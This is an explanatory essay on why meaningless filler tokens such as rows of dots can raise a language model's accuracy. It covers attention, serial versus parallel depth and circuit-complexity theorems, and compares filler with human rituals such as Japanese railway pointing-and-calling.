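# When seemingly meaningless tokens give a language model real computation

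## Background: how a transformer computes and what makes a token meaningless

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one small unit at a time. Some language models answer certain questions more accurately when a row of dots, a count from 1 to 100, or a second copy of the question comes between the question and the answer. None of this added text contains new information. It may let the model do more computation, but it may also help in some other way, or only seem to help.

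In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked a large model for the sum of the atomic numbers of two chemical elements. The question named the elements but not the numbers, so the model had to recall 77 and 35 and then add them. It had to reply at once with just a number, without writing out any reasoning. The model got the sum wrong when nothing came between the question and the answer, but gave the correct answer, 112, when a row of dots was added there. A single success could be luck, and the average gain on such questions is modest (from 21% to 24% correct for the model DeepSeek V3), though some other tasks show much bigger gains.

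### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens. The splits are not always where a person would expect. In the prompts that Brauer and colleagues used, a dot with its space is one token, while the "5" in a counting sequence takes two.

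Essentially all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training and then stay the same while the model answers questions. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the starting vector at position i as

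xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i)

where WE(wᵢ) depends on which token stands at that position and PE(i) depends on the position itself. In this formulation two dots in a row start from different vectors, because they stand in different places. (Many current models bring in the position slightly later, during attention.)

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, about sixty in DeepSeek V3. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so a late layer can use information that an early layer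 added.

The residual stream has far more room than a dot needs. In DeepSeek V3, each vector contains about 7,000 numbers. Elhage and colleagues found that token identity takes up a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions in the vectors that represent tokens. The layers can use most of the rest to store other information, whichever token is at that position.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

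### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. At each position the layer computes three further vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position i and the key at position j together give a score, which measures how relevant position j is to position i:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. Position i then receives Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ, the weighted sum of the values at all positions j up to and including i. The sum stops at i because, in transformers that generate text, a position cannot draw on later positions.

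New text therefore cannot change what the model has already computed at an earlier position, so software can store the keys and values from every layer in a KV cache and reuse them. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* explains that predicting the 1,001st token takes information from all 1,000 tokens before it, and that without a cache the model would have to recompute that information at every step.

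Suppose ten dots follow the question. Each dot is a token, so its vector goes through all sixty layers, just as a word's vector does. In every layer, the dot's position can draw on the whole question and on the dots before it. Its keys and values go into the cache, and the position that produces the answer can draw on them. The ten dots therefore add ten positions at which the model can compute something about the question and store the result for later positions to use.

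A model may not use these positions. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two early commercial models, scored no better with filler than without it.

### Chain of thought, and parallel and serial computation

In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. If it writes "77 + 35 = 112", the 112 comes out of the last layer and goes back into the first as new text, so all sixty layers can build on it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a transformer has no other route from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

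Dots do not provide this route back to the first layer, because the prompt supplies the same next dot whatever the last layer has computed. If the model works something out at a dot in layer 40, later positions can use it only from layer 41 onwards.

How much this limits a model depends on whether the work is parallel or serial. In parallel computation, steps can run side by side because none needs another's result. In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work and finish sooner. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the player has to make a long chain of deductions in order, and extra helpers are of little use.

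The question about atomic numbers has both parallel and serial steps. The model can recall 77 and 35 in parallel, but the addition has to wait for both. Extra dots add positions that can work in parallel, but they do not add layers, so they cannot extend the longest chain of dependent steps beyond what the layers allow. Pfau and colleagues give the formal argument for this limit. Sixty layers are enough for a short chain such as recalling two numbers and adding them. Liu and colleagues caution that a type of problem can be serial in general while many of its instances have parallel solutions, or approximate ones that are good enough in practice.

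### Three kinds of text that add no information

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define filler tokens as a sequence that is the same for every question, so it cannot carry information about any particular question or answer. They tested 17 kinds, including counting, digits of pi and a list of animals. A list of animals means something to a reader, but it is meaningless in relation to the task, which in their main experiments was multiplying two four-digit numbers.

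A pause token is a special token that developers add to the vocabulary and train the model to use. Goyal and colleagues introduced these tokens in 2024 to give models "thinking time", according to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in invented tokens. Unlike a dot, which usually ends a sentence in ordinary text, a pause token has no other function, so training can fit both its starting vector and the model's use of it to this one purpose.

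A repeated question is the same question given two or more times before the model answers. Pfau and colleagues use the word "filler" broadly enough to include this, but I treat it separately because a repeat can do more than add extra positions. Each word in the first copy can draw only on the words before it, while every word in the second copy can draw on the entire question, because a complete copy comes before it. Pfau and colleagues built a task in which the limit on the first copy is severe. They disguised a list of numbers and identified the disguise only in the last token, so the model could not work on the true numbers during its first pass over the list. Repeating such a problem can help because the second copy of the list comes after the disguise has been identified.

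### Four possible explanations for a gain

The model may use the added positions to work on the question itself. If so, the vectors at the dots should vary with the question, and the dots should help only when they come after the question, since earlier positions cannot use information from it. Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question did not improve performance on their tasks, and they recovered intermediate results, such as the two atomic numbers, from the filler positions.

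The added text could also change the model's internal state in much the same way for every question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted long runs of characters such as slashes before the question, where the model could not yet compute anything about it. Six models still improved on two sets of competition mathematics problems, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on one and by 0.2 to 5.2 on the other. Shi and colleagues trace this to attention. The slashes take up some of the attention weight, so the attention output at each word of the question becomes

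new output = λ × old output + shift

where λ is a scaling factor and the shift points in roughly the same direction each time. After the next feed-forward step, fewer values lie close to zero. Shi and colleagues then pushed near-zero values outwards directly, without adding any text, and again saw improvements. This is fairly good evidence that a general change of state can help by itself, although the smallest gains could be noise. It does not account for gains that appear only when the filler follows the question.

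Even when filler tokens come after the question, a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used them to work on it. Baherwani and colleagues blocked filler tokens from drawing on any of the text before them, so the model cannot have used them to work on the question, yet the gain persisted in one multiplication test. They suggest that the extra tokens may have helped by redistributing attention or shifting the position of the answer.

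Filler may also act as a cue about what kind of response to give. One model in the same study, Qwen3.5-397B, normally got about 91% of the multiplication problems right. With lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler, its accuracy fell almost to zero because it abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. A cue can also help. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to reason about two questions in turn, with a penalty for mentioning the second question in the first piece of reasoning. Accuracy on the second question was 96.5%, and it fell to 94.4% when they deleted the first piece. Replacing that piece with a single random token restored the full score, so the model needed some token there but not the content of the reasoning.

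Finally, the gain may be due to chance. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A two-point difference between two separate sets of questions would therefore be weak evidence of a real gain. Using the same questions with and without filler, as Baherwani and colleagues did, usually makes the comparison more precise. Trying many kinds of filler makes a chance gain more likely, since the best of 17 useless fillers will probably look helpful, so they gave more weight to effects that recurred across settings than to any single result.

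These explanations can all be true at once. A row of dots can both hold intermediate results and shift the model's internal state, and part of the measured gain can still be due to chance.

### Why compare filler with ritual

People have habits that raise a similar question. A ritual is a fixed, repeated sequence of acts with no evident causal link to its goal. A superstition is a behaviour that persists because it coincided with success, although it does not contribute to the success. For example, a tennis player might bounce the ball exactly four times before every serve. The bounces do not steer the serve, so the habit may be a superstition. But they might help by focusing the player's attention, setting a steady pace or reducing anxiety. Psychologists have tested for effects of this kind in experiments on rituals.

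The comparison is useful because in both cases the content of the sequence is irrelevant to the task, yet performance may really improve. In either case, we can ask whether the improvement disappears without the sequence and whether a different sequence would work equally well.

But the mechanisms may be quite different. Four bounces take time, and the player's brain keeps working during them. A language model computes nothing while it waits for the next token, so a dot can help only through the computation the layers do when they process it. Models are also much easier to test than players. Researchers can repeatedly give the same model the same question with and without dots, and can copy the stored keys and values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

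## How rituals affect human attention, pacing and performance

A single ritual can involve attention, pacing and reduced anxiety, so it is hard to tell which of them explains its effect. Someone who slowly counts to ten before a speech is thinking about the numbers, probably breathing more slowly, and perhaps expecting the count to help. To find out which matters, researchers need a control activity that differs from the ritual in only one respect, and few experiments come close.

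### Crowding out worry

Boyer (2021), in *Why Ritualized Behavior?*, reprints an influential account of ritual and attention that he and fellow anthropologist Pierre Liénard published in 2006. In this account, people can divide behaviour into gestures lasting a few seconds, episodes such as getting dressed, or long scripts such as eating out. They normally think in episodes, because an episode usually has a goal. A ritual draws their attention to details of the gestures, such as which hand to use, which way to turn and how many times to repeat an action. These gestures have no goals of their own. A person may wash a clean cup, or pile up objects only to put them back in a line. Boyer and Liénard call this goal-demotion.

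Working memory is the small store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. A string of gestures without goals takes up more of this store, because goals normally tie the parts of an action together. Many rituals also include a rule about what to avoid. For example, a person who must circle a pole three times clockwise without looking down has to keep track of both the circling and the rule. Boyer and Liénard propose that such demands "swamp" working memory and temporarily reduce anxiety by leaving little room for worries about germs, intruders or harm to a child.

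Boyer and Liénard built their account largely around obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. Patients often report that these acts bring real but short relief. Boyer and Liénard explain this with the psychologist Dan Wegner's work on thought suppression, in which people tried not to think of something and the thought later came back more strongly. They also predict that a ritual will stop working as it becomes automatic, because it will then take up less working memory, and that the person will respond by adding new rules.

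Boyer and Liénard had very little direct evidence for any of this when they wrote. They acknowledged that hardly anyone had studied how performing a ritual affects attention, and they relied on parallels with patients who had frontal-lobe damage and with Wegner's healthy volunteers. The volunteers were suppressing a neutral thought because an experimenter had asked them to, which is very different from a compulsion. Some clinicians also doubt that swamping fits their patients, who can be quite flexible about how they carry out a ritual.

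Karl and Fischer (2018), in *Rituals, Repetitiveness and Cognitive Load*, tested more directly whether rituals reduce anxiety by swamping working memory. They put some of their 180 students under stress, then gave them one of five activities: a control activity, a mentally demanding task, undirected movement, the demanding task with undirected movement, or ritual-like movement. If swamping explains the effect, a demanding task should also reduce anxiety, but they did not find this. Stressed students moved more repetitively, and more repetition went with lower physical arousal. The results count against swamping as the main explanation, at least for students under mild stress.

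In his 2021 introduction, Boyer also explains that he and Liénard think people usually sacrifice a pig to the ancestors because their elders tell them to, and that the instruction sticks because it touches on dangers people readily notice. They did not mean that people take part in collective ceremonies to relieve anxiety, although several commentators read them that way.

### Pointing and calling on Japanese railways

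Attention can also help when a ritual-like act directs it towards the task. On Japanese railways, a driver who sees a speed-limit sign points at it and reads it aloud, and does the same with the timetable before leaving a station. Railway workers developed this practice, known as pointing and calling, and their employers later made it an official procedure. Many other Japanese industries now use it.

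In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute measured its effect on a simple button-pressing task. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reproduces the results in safety guidance for social welfare facilities:

| What people did before responding | Wrong presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.38% |
| Called only | 1.0% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, to the 0.38% that the institute measured. If calling and pointing each removed their own share of the errors independently, the rate would be close to that, at about 0.32%, so the two parts may help in somewhat different ways. It is hard to tell how precise these figures are, because 0.38% is fewer than four wrong presses in a thousand, and an English account of the experiment by IEEE EMBS, a society for engineers in medicine and biology, gives no sample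 size.

Other laboratory experiments had similar results. Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, trace the research back to a 1965 experiment by Kiyomiya and colleagues. Participants responded to one of five visual signals, presented in random order, after pointing, calling, both or neither. Those who did both made significantly fewer errors. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, confirmed this result and found in a further experiment that pointing and calling also reduced the errors people made when an improper signal prompted them to respond.

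*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) tracked the eyes of 20 students to find out why pointing helps. A triangle or square appeared left or right of centre for three-quarters of a second, and then a second shape appeared in the middle. The students clicked a mouse if the shapes matched. A randomly chosen half pointed at every shape, while the other half kept still. Nobody spoke, so any difference between the groups had to come from the pointing.

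The students who pointed looked directly at the first shape on 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for those who didn't point. That difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. The students who pointed also looked at the shape for longer (0.45 seconds compared with 0.37), and when they missed it, they missed by less.

Their answers were no more accurate, however. Both groups got about 97% right, because Haga had deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking carefully. He did expect the pointing group to notice a small gap in the last triangle more often, but only three of the ten did, against two of the ten who kept still. The experiment therefore shows that pointing moves the eyes to the right place. That would be a natural explanation for why railway workers make fewer mistakes when they point, but the experiment does not establish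 it.

Calling may also help by bringing the right rule to mind. Shinohara and colleagues had 20 adults judge pairs of digits by one of three rules, with a cue before each pair showing which rule applied. When the rule kept changing, people responded faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. They made no more mistakes and did not find the task more tiring. But pointing and calling also affected how long they spent preparing before the digits appeared, so they may have done part of the work earlier rather than faster.

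In a joint project by the Railway Technical Research Institute and Rikkyo University, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) ran five experiments on five ways that pointing and calling might prevent errors, including faster eye movements and stronger memory. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* reports support for all five.

Brain measurements provide some further evidence, but it is much weaker. IEEE EMBS describes a driving-simulator experiment with only five participants, in which blood flow at the front of the brain rose most when people both pointed and called. Greater blood flow shows that the brain was more active, as expected when someone moves an arm and talks, but not that they drove better.

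Pointing and calling resembles a ritual in that it is formal, repetitive and always done the same way. However, it does not quite fit the definition of a ritual as a sequence with no evident causal link to its goal, because workers point at the thing they have to check and say what they have seen. These experiments did not test arbitrary gestures or words, so we cannot tell from the results whether an arbitrary gesture would have helped.

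### Slowing down and breathing steadily

Any gesture before a response takes time, and the delay alone may prevent errors. Haga lists four common explanations for pointing and calling, one of which is that people are less likely to press the wrong button in a hurry if they have to do something between seeing a signal and reacting to it. The reaction times from the 1996 experiments give this explanation some support. Shinohara and colleagues likewise describe the procedure as trading speed for accuracy. It makes people carry out each step deliberately, which helps when they are locking up a house but would hinder them in a fast sport. In workplaces with many signals, it can even cause mistakes by leaving workers tired and short of time.

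This kind of pacing does not depend on anything special about rituals, so a compulsory two-second wait might work just as well. None of the four conditions in the 1994 test had participants wait, without pointing, for as long as pointing took, so the test could not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of directing attention.

Rituals can also set the pace of breathing. *Effect of Rosary Prayer and Yoga Mantras on Autonomic Cardiovascular Rhythms* (Bernardi et al., 2001) recorded the breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure of 23 healthy adults as they recited the Ave Maria in Latin, as in the rosary, or a yoga mantra. At the usual speed, each cycle takes about ten seconds and fits a single breath, so both slowed breathing to around six breaths a minute. Most adults at rest breathe at least twice as fast.

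Blood pressure naturally rises and falls in a cycle of about ten seconds too. When breathing has the same rhythm, the two reinforce each other and heart rate swings more widely. Bernardi and colleagues also found that baroreflex sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the heart adjusts its timing when blood pressure changes, rose from 9.5 to 11.5 milliseconds per millimetre of mercury, an increase of about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

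The prayer and the mantra come from different religions and have different meanings, yet their effects were almost the same. The rhythm is therefore the most likely cause, and any phrase of the right length should have the same effect. This is good evidence that a fixed sequence of words can affect the body through its timing alone. But Bernardi and colleagues did not give anyone a task, so their results don't show whether slow recitation helps people think or act more accurately.

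### Does ritual reduce anxiety?

About a century ago the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski suggested that people turn to ritual when they face dangers they cannot control, and that the ritual calms them. There is reasonable evidence that anxiety leads to ritual-like behaviour. In 2015 Lang and colleagues made people anxious in a laboratory and saw their hand movements become more repetitive and rigid, and Karl and Fischer later found something similar. Showing that the behaviour then reduces the anxiety is harder, because anxiety often fades anyway.

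Lang, Krátký and Xygalatas (2022) tested this second claim in *Effects of predictable behavioral patterns on anxiety dynamics*. They proposed that a ritual calms people because it is predictable. An anxious person's brain keeps failing to predict what will happen next, and a repeated movement gives it sensations it can predict perfectly. If so, a ritual should work better as it becomes more familiar, whereas Boyer and Liénard expect it to lose its effect with practice.

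The experiment had 268 students, and Lang and colleagues registered their predictions and analysis in advance so that they couldn't later choose whichever comparison looked best. Each student had three minutes to prepare a speech about an art object, and believed that experts might judge a video of it. The students then spent three minutes on one of three tasks. The ritual group traced a dot that repeated the same pattern on a screen, or read the same verse of an Esperanto poem aloud repeatedly. The control group traced a dot that moved unpredictably, or read the words of the poem in random order. The third group watched a blank grid. All the students then waited three more minutes, still expecting that they might have to speak.

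The control activity differed from the ritual mainly in repetition. It involved as much movement or speech, and hardly anyone recognised the language, so the words were equally meaningless to both groups.

In the model that Lang and colleagues fitted to the data, self-reported anxiety fell by about 29% after the ritual, 21% after the unpredictable activity and 25% after watching the grid. The number of brief rises in skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal, fell by about 33%, 31% and 29%, in the same order.

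The ritual group did best on both measures, but by very little. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was wide. The control group's remaining anxiety could have been anywhere from 9% lower to 36% higher than the ritual group's. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but a small one could still exist. Someone who measured only the ritual group would have seen anxiety fall by more than a quarter and might well have credited the ritual with all of it.

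Many students were never very anxious. After they prepared the speech, their most common anxiety rating was zero out of 100. Lang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the more anxious half. In this half, physical arousal fell more clearly after the ritual than after watching the grid, but the comparison with the unpredictable activity was uncertain. They had not planned to split the sample, so the result needs to be tested in another experiment. They also point out that real rituals are usually familiar and that people often believe in them. In earlier fieldwork, they had found lower anxiety among Hindu women in Mauritius after a familiar prayer, although praying in a temple differs from a laboratory task in many ways besides repetition.

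In *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure*, Hobson, Bonk and Inzlicht (2017) gave people more time to get used to a ritual. Twenty-two students learned a sequence of hand movements and breaths and practised it at home for a week, while 26 others spent the same time touching blocks that moved around a screen. The researchers never called the sequence a ritual. In the laboratory, both groups did a fast task in which they pressed one key for the letter M and another for the much rarer W. They then repeated the sequence or touched the blocks again, and did the task a second time.

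Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. It tends to be stronger in anxious people. In the ritual group it shrank from −4.87 to −1.22 microvolts, a change of about half a standard deviation, while in the control group it hardly changed, from −2.26 to −2.23.

This result could mean that the ritual made mistakes less upsetting, but there are other possible explanations. The ritual group began with a signal about twice as strong as the control group's, and a group that happens to start high will often drift back towards the average. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant at either point. The first four steps of the ritual also included twelve slow, deep breaths, while the block-touching included none. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that relaxation could account for the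 result, in which case it is evidence about pacing.

The change in the brain signal did not lead to better performance. Mistakes on the rare letter rose from 18% to 22% in both groups, probably because the students were getting tired. The students also did not report feeling calmer. Those who rated the ritual as more meaningful and enjoyable made fewer mistakes in the second round, but they gave these ratings afterwards, so they may have liked the ritual because the task had gone well.

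### The word "ritual" and the lucky ball

If rituals work through belief, the same movements should help more when people think of them as a ritual. Brooks and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Don't Stop Believing*, where some participants had to sing the song of that name in front of a stranger. In one ritual, participants drew a picture of their feelings, sprinkled salt on it, counted to five aloud, crumpled the paper and threw it away. Over several experiments, people who did a ritual beforehand reported less anxiety and performed better. The same acts helped less when the researchers described them as "random behaviors".

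This design is strong because the movements, the breathing and the time taken are the same in both groups, and only the description differs. The description may also explain why Hobson and colleagues, who avoided the word "ritual", saw no change in performance.

Francesca Gino was one of the paper's seven authors. Harvard University revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Her involvement does not make the findings on rituals false, but the comparison of the two descriptions is weak evidence until an unconnected team replicates it.

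Research on luck is a reason for caution here, since the effect of luck also depends on belief. In *Keep Your Fingers Crossed!*, Damisch, Stoberock and Mussweiler (2010) had 28 people take ten golf putts each. They told half that their ball had turned out to be lucky, and the others that it was the ball everyone had used. People with the "lucky" ball holed 6.4 putts on average, against 4.8 for the rest, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. In other experiments, people did better on memory and word puzzles when they had their lucky charm with them. Damisch and colleagues concluded that feeling lucky makes people more confident, so they set higher goals and keep trying longer.

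The golf experiment had only 14 people in each group, so the true effect on putting could have been anywhere from close to zero to very large. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014) repeated it twice, with more than a hundred people, and those with the lucky ball did almost exactly as well as everyone else. The replications were not exact copies, and the participants came from a different country, but they found that neither the difficulty of the task nor a weaker belief in luck explained the failure to replicate. They did not repeat the experiments with personal charms, which might work differently from a ball that a stranger calls lucky.

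Superstitions can last even when they don't work. For example, B. F. Skinner's pigeons kept repeating whatever they had been doing when food happened to arrive. A ritual's popularity among athletes is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

### Routines in sport

The evidence for athletes' pre-performance routines is much better. Before a free throw, a basketball player might take a breath, bounce the ball, look at the rim and picture the shot. Rupprecht, Tran and Gröpel (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Pre-Performance Routines in Sports*, combined the results of about sixty studies. In controlled experiments, routines improved performance by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, and helped with or without added pressure.

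An effect of that size would matter to any athlete, but it comes from pooling many small studies. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an improvement, so the true effect may be smaller. In many of the studies, the comparison group had no routine, so attention, extra time, slower breathing and the expectation of doing better could all have contributed.

A routine also differs from a ritual. In an example from Hobson and colleagues, an athlete who puts on her shin pads before a game is following a routine, but it is a ritual if she has to put them on from bottom to top and feels unprepared when she does it the other way. Looking at the rim helps a player aim, whereas the order of the shin pads makes no difference to the game. The results for routines therefore do not show that the arbitrary part of a ritual contributes anything.

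### Which explanation has the best support?

Of the ways rituals might help, improving attention has the best evidence, provided that the act directs attention towards the task. Railway researchers have found fewer errors with pointing and calling in several experiments over three decades, and eye tracking has shown one step in how it could work. There is much less evidence that rituals help by crowding out worry.

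Slow recitation clearly affects breathing and the heart, and pausing before responding probably prevents some hasty errors, but none of these experiments compared a ritual with a plain wait of the same length. The evidence that rituals reduce anxiety is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In the most careful test, rituals had at most a small advantage over other ways of spending three minutes, and the most striking results depend on what people believed about the acts.

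The practice with the best evidence is thus also the least arbitrary. A driver who points at a signal and reads it aloud takes in the relevant information a second time, so the practice is more like repeating a question to a language model than adding a row of dots.

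## Why filler adds parallel computation but not serial steps

A row of dots gives a model extra positions for parallel work, though it contains nothing to reread. It adds no extra layers, because of how information moves through the network.

### The longest path through the layers

The computation can be drawn as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. If h(i, k) is the vector at position i after layer k, then

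h(i, k) = Fₖ(h(1, k−1), h(2, k−1), …, h(i, k−1))

where Fₖ stands for the attention and feed-forward steps of layer k. Everything on the right-hand side comes from one row lower down, and from the same column or one further to the left. Information therefore climbs one row at every step and may move to the right as it climbs. It never moves down or to the left.

Each step in a chain of dependent steps from the question to the answer moves up one row of the grid, so a model with L layers allows at most L steps. This limit is the same whether the chain goes straight up from the last word of the question or passes through a different dot in every layer. Adding N dots adds N columns, or N × L cells, to the grid. With 60 layers and 50 dots, the model has 3,000 more places to compute, but the longest chain still has 60 steps.

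The limit is about L rather than exactly L, because a layer is not a single operation. Within each layer, adding up the weighted values takes slightly longer when there are more positions. Adding n numbers in parallel pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so filler does lengthen the chain, but only by one round per layer each time the text doubles in length.

A written chain of thought avoids this limit because the model feeds each new token back in at the bottom row. If a model writes T tokens of reasoning and each depends on the one before, the longest sequence of dependent steps is roughly T × L.

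A fixed dot carries no information from the model's later layers back to its input, even if the model writes the dot itself. But if the model also decides when to stop writing dots, their number can carry a little information, so the limit on serial steps applies strictly only to a fixed sequence.

### A worked example with six dots

Take the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 8. Do any three of them add up to a multiple of ten? Pfau and colleagues used a harder version of this puzzle, and described how a transformer could solve it with filler. Four numbers form six pairs, so six dots can take one pair each:

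| Dot | Its pair | Last digit of the sum | Third number needed | Is it elsewhere in the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3, 8 | 1 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 5, 8 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 2, 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

In one layer, the model adds each dot's two numbers. In the next layer, it checks the list for the number each dot still needs. One more layer lets it check, at the answer position, whether any dot has a match. Here three dots have a match, all from the same triple of 3, 5 and 2.

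No dot depends on another dot's result, so the model can process all six at the same time. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, so it needs 66 dots, but still only three layers. The dots are identical tokens, so the model has to use each dot's position to determine which pair to process there. Pfau and colleagues supplied extra information about position to make this easier.

A model doesn't need filler for a puzzle this small, because it could count how often each of the ten digits appears, and those counts determine the answer. Pfau and colleagues blocked this shortcut by replacing each digit with a short string of digits and requiring the sum in every place to end in zero. As the strings get longer, there are soon too many possible ones to count this way.

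The argument that long lists overload a model without filler is rough. Attention compares positions in pairs, which gives about n² comparisons per layer for a list of n items, while the number of triples grows as n³. This makes a gain from filler plausible, but it does not rule out other ways to solve the task without filler.

Whether filler helps depends on the method as well as the problem. A person might check the first digit of each triple and check the second only if the first passes. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler cannot reproduce such a method, because each step depends on the result of an earlier one. A model that has only seen solutions of this kind would have to discover the parallel method by itself.

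### When each step needs the previous result

In the shell game, a ball lies under one of several cups and someone swaps the cups in pairs. Suppose the ball starts at position 1 and the swaps are 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, then 1 with 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to 3, then back to 1. A dot assigned to the third swap can retrieve "1 with 3", but the model cannot compute where that swap sends the ball until it has applied the first two. A model with L layers that follows the ball through one swap per layer can follow it through only L swaps, however many dots it has.

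In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem state tracking. In their example, a program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables, and the model has to predict the final value of one. When they trained a small transformer on such a task, its accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew.

A faster method combines the first two swaps into one rearrangement, which doesn't require knowing where the ball is. Whatever was in position 1 ends up in 3, whatever was in 3 ends up in 2, and whatever was in 2 ends up in 1. Other token positions can combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time. Each later round combines the resulting rearrangements in pairs, so eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten.

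The shell game is therefore less serial than it looks. The minimum depth with this method grows only as log₂ of the number of swaps, so a model with 60 layers has enough in principle for a very long game. The depth does still grow, whereas the three-number puzzle needs the same three layers for a list of any length. Other problems appear to be much more serial, such as working out the reward in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. No known method replaces most of the serial steps in these problems with extra width.

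### Circuits as a measure of depth and width

Theorists prove general results about transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes in n bits, passes them through gates that each perform a simple logical operation, and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, which corresponds roughly to the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds roughly to the number of steps that must happen in order.

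A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every n. They usually also require a family to be uniform, which means that one simple procedure can build all of its circuits. Otherwise someone could hide the answers to unsolvable problems in the designs. A complexity class is then the set of problems that circuits of a certain kind can solve:

- AC⁰ allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. The depth must stay the same as n grows, and the size must be polynomial, which means at most about nᶜ for some fixed c.
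- TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when the number of active inputs exceeds a set value. These gates can count.
- TCᵈ is the same as TC⁰ except that the depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵈ. ACᵈ extends AC⁰ in the same way.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, and a depth that grows in proportion to log n. It contains TC⁰ and lies within TC¹.

Parity shows why threshold gates matter. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One threshold gate can test whether there is at least one 1, another whether there are at least two, and so on. The alternating sum of their results, t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − …, equals 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. All the tests can run at once, so the depth stays fixed. Parity is therefore in TC⁰, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC⁰.

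The hardest forms of the shell game are in NC¹, and most theorists believe they are not in TC⁰. If so, circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot solve these games at every length, even with threshold gates.

### What filler adds in theory

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler can make a transformer more powerful. In their theorems, a pause token is a blank token after the input, so the results also apply to dots. They first considered transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits and whose vectors at each position may grow in proportion to log n. With a polynomial number of blank tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰.

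In the proof, the blank tokens form a circuit. Some stand for gates and others for the wires between them, and their position vectors encode which gate connects to which. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. The first copies the current values to the wire tokens, and the second adds them up at each gate token and applies the gate's rule. The number of tokens limits the circuit's size, and the number of layers limits its depth.

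Without blank tokens, these transformers have only n positions, so a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any of them. AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits, so London and Kanade conclude that the transformers are strictly weaker without blank tokens. This result holds for non-uniform families. For uniform families, they proved a gap only between transformers of the same fixed depth, and only when the number of blank tokens may grow faster than any polynomial.

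They also proved that blank tokens do not replace layers. However many layers a transformer has, a model with some larger fixed number of layers can solve additional problems, even when both models can use any polynomial number of blank tokens. This turns the path argument into a theorem about what models can compute, without relying on any unproved conjecture.

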